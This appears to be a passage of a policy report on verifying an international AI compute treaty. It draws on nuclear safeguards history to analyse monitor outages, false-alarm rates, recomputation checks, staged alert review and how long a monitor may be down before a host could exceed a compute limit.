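The workshop at Karaj, west of Tehran, made rotor tubes and bellows, which are parts of the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Four IAEA cameras recorded the work there under Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers. Before any equipment broke, the IAEA had already lost access to what the cameras were recording. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021) notes that Iran was withholding all the monitoring data collected since February 2021.

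An attack that Iran blamed on Israel damaged the site in June 2021. Iran then took down all four cameras, and inspectors didn't see them again until September 4. Bloomberg reported that one was severely damaged and two appeared intact. The fourth had been destroyed, and its recording unit and storage medium were missing.

The missing video probably covered about a month. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring*, inspectors had last replaced the data storage in Iran's monitoring equipment in late May. If they also replaced it at Karaj then, the missing unit held the video from that point until the attack. The IAEA would have needed that video to work out how many centrifuge parts Iran made in the weeks before the cameras stopped.

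Iran gave separate explanations for the removed cameras and the lost video. In mid-September Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, acknowledged that it had removed the damaged cameras, and said they were unnecessary because other parties weren't complying with the nuclear deal (Karimi and Debre, 2021, *Iran's Nuclear Chief Admits Removal Of Damaged IAEA Cameras*). This was a political reason for removing the cameras and didn't explain the lost video. In December an unnamed official of the same organization said that the sabotage had destroyed the storage device too (Tasnim News Agency, *Official Rejects IAEA's Account of Camera Memory at Iran's Nuclear Site*). When journalists asked Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, whether the device could have vanished in the attack, he answered, "We have doubts about that" (Khera, 2021, *UN nuclear chief casts 'doubt'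 on missing Iran data*).

The doubts were reasonable, but they weren't proof. A blast that wrecks a camera can also wreck its recorder, although some fragments would probably survive. Iran had kept the debris for more than two months before inspectors saw it, so even a full set of fragments would have been weak evidence of what happened in June.

The evidence about access is much better. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) gives an almost daily account of the dispute. On September 12, Grossi and Eslami agreed that inspectors could service the monitoring equipment and replace its storage media. The media would stay in Iran under both sides' seals, which preserved the recordings without letting the IAEA watch them. From September 20 to 22, Iran allowed this work everywhere it was needed except the Karaj workshop.

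The IAEA then wrote to Iran on three consecutive days. In the last letter, it proposed that inspectors install new cameras if the workshop was ready to operate, or confirm that nobody had restarted production if Iran was still refurbishing it. Iran sent no formal reply, and when the inspectors arrived on September 26, it refused to let them into the workshop. Damage from the attack could explain why the workshop wasn't ready for cameras, but not why inspectors couldn't look at an idle workshop. Grossi reported that the refusal was contrary to what the two sides had agreed two weeks earlier.

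Iran and the IAEA agreed on replacement cameras on December 15, nearly six months after the attack, but did not resolve the question of the missing unit. Crisis Group, which researches armed conflicts, reported that Iran later moved the workshop's machines to Natanz, where IAEA seals showed that they were not operating. But without the cameras' recordings, the IAEA couldn't confirm whether Iran had started making centrifuge parts in Esfahan. Iran's envoy said the agency would not get the memory cards until Iran resumed implementing the nuclear deal. Inspectors also couldn't fill the gap by remeasuring, as they can in a fuel store, because they can't count parts that have left a workshop for an unknown destination.

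### The Russian stations in August 2019

On August 8, 2019, an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. US officials later concluded that it happened while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the sea. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) has a worldwide network of stations, some of which filter the air for radioactive particles. Particles from the accident could have given foreign scientists clues about what had exploded.

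Two of the Russian stations that do this, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data on August 10. Two more, at Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped on August 13. The CTBTO said the station operators had reported communication and network problems. By about August 20, some of the Russian stations were transmitting again and had started to send data they had stored in the meantime.

The timing looks suspicious, as does the fact that four stations far apart stopped sending data within four days, but a fault in a shared network could have had the same effect. The technical explanation became less convincing when Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said that countries supplied the data voluntarily and that the accident was no business of the CTBTO. A country with a broken network doesn't need to argue that it may withhold the data, though a diplomat might do so anyway.

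If the stations kept sampling the air while the link was down, the outage delayed the CTBTO's data but left no permanent gap. The delay could still have helped Russia, since it covered the days when outside interest in the accident was highest. It couldn't hide the explosion, because other stations in the network had already detected its ground vibrations and low-frequency sound.

Russia faced no penalty. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, so the CTBTO had no right to send inspectors.

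### Governments that removed monitors openly

North Korea disabled its monitoring equipment openly, without claiming that anything had broken. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it had frozen its plutonium program at Yongbyon, where IAEA seals and cameras helped verify the freeze. In December 2002, after the United States stopped the fuel oil deliveries that were part of the deal, North Korea announced that it would restart its reactor. It asked the IAEA to remove the seals and cameras, then began cutting the seals and disabling the cameras itself. It ordered the inspectors out, and they left at the end of the month.

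In January 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board reported the matter to the UN Security Council in February, but the council imposed no sanctions until after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006. By then, governments had known for nearly four years that North Korea had ended the monitoring.

Iran's removals in June 2022 were also public, and were a response to a resolution by the IAEA's board criticizing Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Around the time the resolution passed, Iran began taking out monitoring equipment it had accepted under the 2015 deal, including 27 cameras. Grossi warned that the agency would be unable to piece together what Iran was doing if the cameras stayed off for more than three or four weeks. They stayed off far longer, and the IAEA later reported that it had lost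 continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors and bellows.

A government that removes monitors openly usually wants others to notice, either because it is leaving an agreement or because it wants something in return for staying. A faked failure would suit a government that wants to keep the benefits of membership while it cheats, which is the covert adversary that the AI verification designs assume. The open removals are therefore weak evidence of how often states fake failures, but they show that a verifier can know who ended the monitoring and still be unable to restore it.

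### When another state causes the loss

Karaj was an early example of a loss that the host probably did not cause. A much bigger one followed in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. In early July Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which withdrew its inspectors. They later returned to some facilities that the attacks had not hit. By November 2025 the IAEA still hadn't verified the material at the bombed sites and reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge there. The material included most of Iran's stock of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, close to weapons grade.

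Iran didn't choose the attacks, but it did choose how much access to give inspectors afterward. Its reluctance may have had a motive other than concealment, since a government that has just been bombed may fear that an inspection report would tell the attackers what survived. Whatever the motive, the verifier still can't account for the material. Treating it as accounted for because the host was attacked would defeat the purpose of the monitoring, while treating the loss as a violation would punish the host for an attack it suffered.

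The IAEA handled this problem sensibly at Karaj. Its September 2021 complaint faulted Iran for refusing access, which was Iran's own decision, and not for the damaged cameras. It described the result as a loss of information rather than as evidence of secret production. Separating equipment damage from refused access would matter even more in a compute treaty, because the rival that relies on the monitors may also be able to attack the data center. If any long gap in monitoring counted against the host, the rival could create a violation by sabotaging the site.

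### What raised suspicion, and what followed

Timing drew attention in all three disputed cases, but it is weaker evidence of cheating than it seems. The event that makes a monitoring gap useful to a cheater may also break the equipment, as the attack at Karaj did. At KANUPP, the withdrawal of Canadian support led Pakistan to build its own fuel plant and made the reactor harder to maintain. Even accidental equipment failures would therefore have coincided with the new opportunity to divert fuel.

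Clustering has a similar weakness. Four independent stations are unlikely to all fail within a few days, but stations that share a network, a contractor or a power supply can fail together. A verifier can judge a cluster of failures only if it knows in advance what the monitors have in common.

Refusal of access is better evidence because the host chooses it. An innocent host with a broken camera usually benefits from a quick replacement, which ends the suspicion. A host that refuses one either has something to hide or values something else more, such as bargaining power or military secrecy. Iran may well have wanted bargaining power in 2021, since it was using access to monitoring data as leverage over the nuclear deal. A refusal therefore shows that the host has chosen to prolong the gap, but doesn't prove that it staged the failure. Inspectors can document the refusal without working out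 what happened to the equipment.

Suspicion mostly led to negotiation. The IAEA got better equipment at KANUPP after more than a year of talks, and new cameras for Karaj after almost six months. No host in the three disputed cases faced a significant penalty for the gap in monitoring. *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able to Safeguard More Nuclear Materials* (Roberts 2012) argues that better detection won't deter a state that expects to ignore, delay or withstand the consequences. The Pakistani case supports this argument particularly well, because the United States had both the most leverage and the strongest reason to overlook the problem. A compute treaty between the United States and China could face the same conflict of interest if one side needed the other's cooperation on trade or in a military crisis.

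### Why the record can't show how common faked failures are

If a host stages an equipment failure successfully, inspectors record an accident. The known cases are therefore the ones where something else attracted attention, such as a new fuel plant, an air attack or an explosion. A week-long camera outage at a quiet site would not be among them, even if the host had caused it.

A record with no exposed cases is weak evidence that no host has staged an outage. Suppose that a monitoring system has had 1,000 outages, that hosts staged ten of them, and that inspectors have a 10 percent chance of exposing each staged one. The chance that they expose none is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If they expose none, the files will contain 1,000 apparent accidents, as they would if every host had been honest.

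The IAEA's low equipment failure rates include any staged failures, so staging can't be routine. However, a cheater may need only one well-timed gap in monitoring.

The record is also biased toward overcounting deception. Pakistan, Iran and Russia were already under suspicion when their monitors stopped, so analysts examined those failures closely and remembered them. Similar failures in a trusted country would probably have drawn little attention. Some cases that look like deception may just be accidents in countries that other governments distrust.

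Roberts looks at Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea, which all pursued illicit nuclear activities while the IAEA apparently met its own goals for timely detection. The IAEA detected the violation only in North Korea, with help from US satellite images. Iraq's program came to light around the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors then learned that some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site they already visited, in buildings their agreement did not cover. An Iranian opposition group provided the initial evidence about Iran, and Libya announced its own program.

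Iraq, Iran and Libya, then, evaded the IAEA mainly by working where it had no monitors, which may be why there are so few disputed equipment failures to study. That scarcity is less reassuring for a compute treaty. If tracking chips makes secret data centers hard to build, as the treaty's designers hope, a government that wants to cheat will have more reason to do it inside a declared site, where it would have to get past working monitors or wait for them to fail.

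## How many false alarms can a treaty absorb?

Working monitors sometimes raise an alert when nothing is wrong. A treaty with 50,000 monitors in one country could probably absorb thousands of these false alarms a year if simple checks cleared nearly all of them. If every alert led to an inspection, it could absorb perhaps twenty. Engineers can measure how often monitors raise false alarms and how many of those a review fails to clear, but negotiators must agree on how many inspections to allow. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on that number for underground nuclear tests.

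### One threshold and two kinds of error

Most monitors measure something and raise an alert when the result passes a threshold. The false-alarm probability is the chance that an honest host's result passes the threshold, and the detection probability is the chance that a violator's result does.

Nuclear material accounting shows how the two are connected. A plant's operator takes the opening stock, adds the material that came in, and subtracts what went out and what is left. This imbalance should be zero if nothing is missing, but measurement errors push it up or down. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual rule, which is to raise an alarm if the imbalance exceeds two to three standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical size of the measurement error.

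Suppose that someone removes an amount equal to three standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, the choice of threshold has these effects:

| Threshold, in standard deviations | False-alarm probability | Chance of detecting the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 91% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 16% |

Raising the threshold from two to three cuts false alarms by a factor of 17 but increases the share of such losses that the system misses from a sixth to half, and no choice of threshold improves both figures.

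Better measurement improves both detection and the false alarm rate. If the operator halves the measurement error, the same loss equals six standard deviations, and an alarm threshold of three standard deviations catches it 99.9 percent of the time with the same 0.13 percent chance of a false alarm. This is why safeguards specialists keep working to reduce measurement error.

Adding a second detection method helps less than it seems to. *Combining Inspection and Unattended Monitoring* (Jarman and Smith, 2016) shows that the detection probabilities of continuous monitoring and periodic sampling are fairly easy to combine. For example, two independent methods that each catch 70 percent of violations catch 91 percent between them. But their false alarms also add up, unless the treaty requires both methods to agree before anyone treats the result as an alert.

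### What nuclear accounting accepts, and how often it decides

In 1977 an advisory group gave the IAEA numerical values for four detection goals, including the false-alarm probability. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA accepted the values as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements. The rule that Burr and colleagues describe implies a false-alarm probability between about 0.13 and 2.3 percent, somewhat stricter than the 5 percent conventional in many scientific fields.

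Writing one of these percentages into a compute treaty would be a problem because they apply to each decision, and nuclear accounting involves few decisions. A large reprocessing plant traditionally closes its material balance every 10 to 30 days. Burr and colleagues propose that analysts evaluate data as often as every day but decide only once a year whether to raise an alarm. A yearly decision is practical because many plants partly shut down and clean out their equipment once a year, which leaves most of the material in forms that are easy to measure.

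At a threshold of two standard deviations, a monitor that makes one decision a year raises a false alarm about once in 44 years. At the same threshold, a monitor that makes one decision a day raises about eight a year, and one that judges each five-second stretch of a chip's work on its own raises more than 140,000 a year.

To limit that monitor to one false alarm in ten years, its designer would need a threshold of about 5.5 standard deviations. A single reading would then have less than a 1 percent chance of revealing the three-standard-deviation loss in the table. These figures assume that successive readings are independent and that very rare errors still follow the bell curve. Real instruments probably satisfy neither assumption, so a designer would have to measure the false alarm rate rather than calculate it.

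Nuclear plants have continuous data too. At the THORP reprocessing plant in England, instruments measured the liquid volume in the tanks every few seconds, but the plant closed a full material balance less than once a week because it measured plutonium concentrations less often. A compute treaty could also combine continuous data collection with infrequent decisions.

The drawback is delay. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy*, which compares methods for deciding as data arrive, points out that no procedure can be both the most sensitive and the fastest. A treaty monitor has less time than a nuclear accountant. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, put the typical training time of a frontier model at about 100 days. A verifier that decided once a year could easily discover a prohibited run only after the host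 had finished and copied the model.

### An invented regime with 50,000 monitors

One spurious alert every ten years would be excellent performance for a monitor. A country with 100 monitored data centers, each containing 500 such monitors, would still get 5,000 spurious alerts a year, or about 14 a day.

Now suppose the host commits one real violation a year and the monitors raise an alert for nine in ten violations. The verifier receives an average of 0.9 real alerts a year, along with the 5,000 spurious ones, so about one alert in 5,600 is real.

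Suppose also that the treaty allows the verifier 20 challenge inspections a year, which it can demand at short notice when it suspects a violation. That is one inspection for every 250 alerts. If the verifier had to pick alerts at random, it would have about a 0.4 percent chance of following up the alert from the real violation. Inspectors would confirm almost no violations, even though the monitors would detect 90 percent of them.

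A larger quota wouldn't solve this. Inspectors would have to make 2,500 visits a year, or 25 to each data center, to follow up even half the alerts. States that accept inspections usually want a limit on them. Under standard safeguards agreements, for instance, the IAEA may spend at most 50 person-days a year on routine inspections of a reactor.

Resolving the alerts remotely would take much less work than inspecting a site for each one. If each alert took an analyst two hours, 5,000 alerts a year would take 10,000 hours, which is full-time work for about six people. The regime could therefore handle 14 alerts a day, but not if each one led to an inspection or an accusation.

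Two of these assumptions favor the treaty. The first is the low false alarm rate. Kimpson's single false alarm in 8.8 hours is a poor basis for an estimate, but it implies a rate about 10,000 times higher, at which 50,000 monitors would raise almost 50 million alerts a year. The second is that the host cheats every year, which makes a larger share of alerts real. If the treaty deterred most cheating and a violation happened only once a decade, about one alert in 56,000 would be real.

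### Mismatches in recomputation

Recomputation has the best published error rates of any AI monitoring method. Honest work fails the check surprisingly often if the check is strict. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which researchers ran the same input through the same model 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, even though they had told the model always to choose its most likely next token. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

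When Karvonen and colleagues gave the host and the verifier the same random seed, which fixes the chance element in the choice of tokens, more than 98 percent of tokens matched. But an answer can contain hundreds of tokens, so even rare mismatches can affect many answers. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested four models and found mismatches in only 0.4 to 1.75 percent of tokens, but at least one mismatch in 41 to 87 percent of complete responses. A verifier that treated any mismatch as an alert would flag most of the honest work on three of the four models.

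Verifiers can reduce these errors by considering the size of each mismatch. Most honest mismatches happen when two tokens are almost tied and a rounding error reverses their order. Karvonen and colleagues measure how strongly the replay preferred a different token, average this over many tokens, and compare the result with a threshold set from honest runs. They tested the method at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. When the verifier used the same type of chip and the same software as the host, a few thousand tokens revealed even small departures from the declared settings. When they pooled results from different types of chips, the smallest departures on one model became hard to tell from honest noise.

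A treaty could reduce false alarms by requiring the replay clusters to match the host's equipment. It would also have to define honest work. Results from one widely used software package differed from the reference results about as much as results produced with deliberately reduced numerical precision. Karvonen and colleagues left the package out of their main honest baseline and noted that the user must decide whether such a difference is acceptable. Under a treaty, two rival states would have to agree on this before the first alert.

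Work by AI agents also needs an agreed tolerance. An agent may search the web or call other programs, so repeating its task can legitimately give a different result. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) notes that exact matching rejects every legitimate re-run of a step that involves chance. It proposes fixing a measure of difference and a threshold when the host first commits to the work, and recording details such as what the outside programs returned.

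### A test that limits false alarms over time

If each check has a 1 percent false-positive rate, false alarms accumulate as the checks continue. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues demonstrated this with an older rule that classifies individual tokens as safe, suspicious or dangerous. When they set it to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token, it flagged 98 to 100 percent of honest streams of 250 responses. The test is a little harsh on the older rule, because its designers had not specified how a verifier should combine evidence over time. But a treaty that left this unspecified would get a similar result.

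Their alternative works like a gambler who bets against the host's honesty. The gambler begins with a stake of 1 and can bet on each response. If the response contains a mismatch that rounding errors seldom cause, the stake grows. If it doesn't, the stake shrinks. Suppose that 10 percent of honest responses contain such a mismatch. The largest bet allowed multiplies the stake by 5.5 when one appears and by 0.5 when none does. For an honest host the average is

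0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

so the gambler can't expect to gain. A gambler who makes only fair bets has at most one chance in 200 of ever turning a stake of 1 into 200, however long the game lasts. The monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 200, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.5 percent. The researchers allow another 0.5 percent for mistakes in estimating how honest responses behave. The total is 1 percent for the whole period of monitoring, with no limit on its length.

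In the experiments, the test raised no false alarms in any of the resampled honest streams. It also caught the cruder kind of cheating on all four models, typically within 6 to 14 responses. But it missed most of the faintest deviations, particularly on models with noisier honest outputs, so the trade-off between false alarms and missed cheating remains.

The guarantee also depends on conditions staying the same. If the host changes its model, its software or the mix of requests it serves, the verifier may have to recalibrate, and each recalibration brings a new 1 percent allowance. If every monitor in the invented regime could use such a test, they would produce at most 500 false alarms on average per calibration. Four calibrations a year would bring the limit to 2,000, which is fewer than 5,000 but still a hundred times the inspection quota.

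### Can a treaty remove the noise altogether?

If an honest replay always matched the original exactly, the verifier could treat any mismatch as meaningful. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) warn that even a correct computation may not match bit for bit when an auditor repeats it, and that small differences can build up over a training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives a more hopeful view of inference, identifying six obstacles to exact replay and a fairly simple remedy for each.

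The strongest evidence for exact replay comes from Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026). Cankaya ran models from several developers on rented Nvidia chips, using ordinary software with no special settings for reproducibility. Repeated runs were identical to the last bit, even on different physical chips, as long as the chip model, software versions, number format and division of work among chips stayed the same. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature* describes earlier tests of dozens of setups, nearly all of which gave the same result.

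The exceptions were some models with integer-quantized weights, which developers have compressed into small whole numbers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends integer arithmetic as the simplest way to make results reproducible, and that can still be right, because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order. But some software converts the compressed weights back into decimals and then adds the partial results in whatever order they arrive, which can change the total. A treaty could therefore approve specific software rather than a number format.

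Exact replay matters because verifiers check so many samples. In Cankaya's calculation, if a host misreports a share *p* of its records, the chance that *k* random samples include at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a host misreports 0.1 percent of its records, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one misreported record, no matter how many records there are in total. If each check had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, an honest host would face 32 false alarms per round on average. Exact replay would prevent false alarms caused by rounding errors.

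Poor bookkeeping would still cause some false alarms. The host must record its software versions and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chips process together at each step. Adding other requests to the batch usually changed the results slightly, and a major update of Nvidia's software changed the model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent. So if a technician updates a server without updating the record, every sample from that server could fail at once. These false alarms would be easier to explain than random noise because they would share a cause.

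Cankaya tested only inference. Training more often uses operations that add numbers in an unpredictable order, although leading developers already prefer alternatives. A treaty that allows some training would probably have to keep its tolerance in place longer than a treaty that allows only inference.

Random bit errors would remain in either case. If the error happened during the replay, a second replay will match the record and clear the host. If it happened during the original run, the record is wrong and every replay will differ from it. The verifier then has to judge whether one altered result could have served any purpose, which is easier if the same server's other samples all match.

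### Power readings, telemetry and AI reviewers

Monitors that infer a chip's activity from its physical behavior make more mistakes, or at least there is less evidence that they are accurate. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that recognizes training from the readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves. It was right 98.2 percent of the time across nine chip models.

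Accuracy counts both false alarms and missed detections, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. But if the classifier is equally accurate on honest and dishonest work, and one workload in 1,000 is hidden training, it would flag about 18 honest workloads and the one dishonest one in every 1,000. Roughly one flag in 19 would be correct, which is useful for deciding what to replay but far too weak to support an accusation.

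Network and hardware records could serve the same purpose. Seferis and Fist propose sorting workloads into training, inference and non-AI work using metrics such as network traffic, energy use and chip utilization, most of which cloud providers already collect. They think this is probably feasible, but their argument depends on assumptions about what providers can record and share. A treaty would also need error rates measured in real data centers, where scientific simulations and other unusual work could look like training.

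AI models could also review logs and camera footage, and a verifier with so many alerts would surely want to use them. There seem to be no published false-alarm rates for AI reviewers doing this work. A reviewer trained to avoid missing violations might well flag too much, because developers can always reduce missed violations by accepting more false alarms. Until someone measures their error rates on realistic records, it would be safer to let AI reviewers rank alerts than decide which ones reach an inspector.

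### Clearing alerts in stages

A verifier can keep sensitive monitors and still send out few inspectors if it reviews alerts in stages. The cheapest checks come first and handle the most alerts, and people see only what the software can't explain. For a mismatch in recomputation, the review might go like this:

1. Software repeats the replay. If the mismatch disappears, the fault was in the verifier's equipment.
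2. Software tries similar settings, such as the previous software version or a different batch size. Cankaya found that rounding errors act as a fingerprint of the setup, so a match here would suggest that the host mislabeled its work.
3. Software compares the alert with other records from the same period, including power readings, maintenance notices and other samples from the same server.
4. An analyst asks the host for an explanation and for more data.
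5. If the explanation fails, the verifier requests an inspection.

The automatic steps need little computing power. Cankaya estimates that about three server processors running all day could replay 3,200 samples. The same work might take thirty processors if they had to emulate the arithmetic of AI chips in software.

Applied to the invented regime, with made-up but plausible success rates, the review gives these results:

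| Stage | Spurious alerts arriving each year | Spurious alerts left | Real alerts that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic repeat and search for wrong settings | 5,000 | 500 | 98% |
| Automatic comparison with other records | 500 | 50 | 95% |
| Analysts question the host | 50 | 10 | 95% |

Inspectors would follow up ten false alerts a year, using half of their quota. A real violation would have about an 80 percent chance (0.9 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95) of triggering an alert that passes all three stages, compared with 0.4 percent when the verifier chose alerts at random. About one inspection in 14 would find a violation.

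The review lets through one spurious alert in 500, so the quota of 20 inspections a year could absorb roughly 10,000 spurious alerts, or one per monitor every five years. The practical limit is lower, because that would leave no spare inspections. If each monitor raised a spurious alert every month, 1,200 a year would survive the review, which is 60 times the quota.

The calculation assumes that false alarms occur independently and that each stage has an independent chance of explaining them. A design fault breaks both assumptions. For example, a fault like the one that made the IAEA's digital cameras lose the date could send hundreds of unexplained alerts through every stage within a few weeks. The treaty would need a way to group alerts with a suspected common cause and investigate them together.

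Each stage can also dismiss a real violation, and a cheater would want to imitate the fault that the software dismisses most often. The verifier can measure how often real violations are dismissed by feeding in test cases, as Kimpson did with work known to be training. It can also send a small random sample of dismissed alerts through the full review. If analysts find that the automatic stages dismissed even one real violation, the 98 and 95 percent figures in the table are probably too optimistic.

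### Three inspections or seven

Better review reduces the number of inspections a verifier needs, but governments must still decide how many unexplained alerts to tolerate. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates this with the negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so monitoring the ban would have produced false alarms. Inspections could have resolved some of them, but would also have given the inspecting side opportunities to spy.

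The two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed later that year banned all tests except underground ones, the category that needed intrusive inspection. Daley argues that three and seven were both political judgments about how much uncertainty the government should accept, and that neither came from technical experts.

Simple arithmetic supports this reading. Suppose, for illustration, that seismologists could not explain 100 tremors a year. Inspecting three of them at random would have covered 3 percent, and inspecting seven would have covered 7 percent. A government planning one secret test would have run little risk of inspection either way, so it is hard to see how a technical analysis could have justified accepting seven inspections but not three.

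But inspectors would not have chosen at random. If other intelligence had narrowed the 100 tremors to ten, seven inspections would have covered most of them, while three would have covered less than a third. The number of inspections could then have mattered a great deal, and Daley acknowledges that it did. Daley also notes that the sides disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so the gap between three and seven may not have been what prevented a complete ban.

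Daley's broader argument draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. Technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions, since instruments have detection limits and false alarms have measurable rates. Within that range, political actors decide what is adequate, and some use real uncertainty for their own purposes. Opponents of the test ban could choose the assumptions most favorable to a cheater and treat any remaining risk as disqualifying. Opponents of a compute treaty could do the same with every unexplained alert.

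Daley expects this problem to reinforce itself. A host that fears spying will share less data, which leaves the verifier less certain, and the verifier's domestic critics will then demand more intrusive monitoring. Each false alarm would add to the pressure because the host has to disclose something to clear it. A rival could learn how reliable a country's computing capacity is even from a record of outages, and could analyze stored data again later with better AI.

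In the invented regime, if the host stopped answering analysts' questions and the last stage of review could not clear any alerts, 50 spurious alerts a year would remain instead of ten. The verifier would have more than twice as many unexplained alerts as inspections. It would probably ask for a larger inspection quota, and the host would probably think the request confirmed its fears.

Daley doesn't think any procedure can take the politics out of this, but suggests ways to narrow the argument. The parties would agree in advance which kinds of cheating the tests should cover, have independent teams repeat the tests, and publish the results with their margins of error. Monitoring channels would let the host check what the verifier had collected and kept. Joint testing before an agreement has a precedent in the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and trying out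 ideas that later became part of the nuclear test ban's verification system.

AI is moving too fast for another twenty-year program, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing that could begin as parallel national or unofficial exercises. Participants could run monitors in ordinary data centers for months and count the false alarms. Negotiators would then know whether a quota of 20 inspections had to cover ten unexplained alerts a year or a thousand.

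## How long may a monitor be down before it matters?

How long a monitor may be down before it matters depends mostly on how many chips it covers and how much computing the treaty prohibits. If a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, an unmonitored site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach the limit in about seven hours, while one with 16 would need about five years. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision.) So a treaty can't sensibly give every host the same grace period, the time a host has to restore a failed monitor before stricter measures apply.

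### How the IAEA sets its deadlines

Nuclear inspectors face a similar question when they decide how long to go between visits to a plant. The IAEA starts from the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a material into the metal parts of a bomb. It then sets a timeliness goal, the longest time that should pass between a diversion and its detection. The conversion times below come from the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, and the goals come from the 2001 edition.

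| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The 2022 edition keeps the conversion times but replaces the fixed goals with performance targets that the IAEA chooses for each state. FDD noted in 2017 that the IAEA's internal guidelines still required minimum timeliness goals, although the agency had stopped publishing whether it met them. The figures in the last column are therefore best read as defaults.

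For its conversion times, the IAEA pessimistically assumes that the state has already built and tested every plant it needs and has finished the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. Even so, the detection goals are looser than the conversion times suggest. A state could turn stolen plutonium metal into bomb parts within ten days, but the goal allows a month for detection. The conversion time excludes transport and final assembly, which would take up some of the difference.

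The goals also depend on how much material a bomb needs. The IAEA assumes 8 kilograms of plutonium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* lists much smaller amounts, down to 1 kilogram for a one-kiloton weapon built by a technically advanced state, and notes that lower quantities could significantly change the conversion times. Limits on compute have the same weakness, because a skilled developer needs fewer operations to train the same model.

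The IAEA may accept longer detection times in a state where it has concluded that there are no undeclared nuclear activities, presumably because a state without a secret conversion plant can't use diverted material quickly. This reasoning doesn't carry over to data centers, because their chips can switch to prohibited work at once and the model is ready to use when the training run ends.

### From hours to operations

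For compute, the equivalent of a conversion time takes one line of arithmetic:

operations = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization × length of the gap

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 H100-equivalents perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so 10²⁴ operations take about 25,000 seconds, or seven hours. The table gives the time to reach four possible limits.

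| H100-equivalents without a working monitor | 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 months | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The two lower limits come from the most detailed draft treaty so far, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². For models that already existed when the treaty took effect, it would ban further training above 10²³. That last limit is the tightest in practice, because a host with a frontier model on its disks could exceed it in about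 an hour.

The paper uses its own version of this calculation to decide which clusters can go unmonitored, and sets the limit at 16 H100s. A cluster of that size would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. These times are shorter than those in the table because the paper assumes 50 percent utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast on these chips. A cautious drafter would use the same assumptions and divide every time in the table by 2.5. The largest site listed would then reach 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours.

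If the other monitors at a site still work, the verifier should count only the chips that the failed monitor covered. When a tap covering 10,000 chips fails at a 100,000-chip site, the host would need three days to reach 10²⁴ on those chips, compared with seven hours on the whole site. The verifier also needs a reliable count. Under the MIRI draft, hosts would update a register of their chips at least every 90 days, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. A host therefore couldn't make an outage look less serious afterward by claiming that half its chips had been broken.

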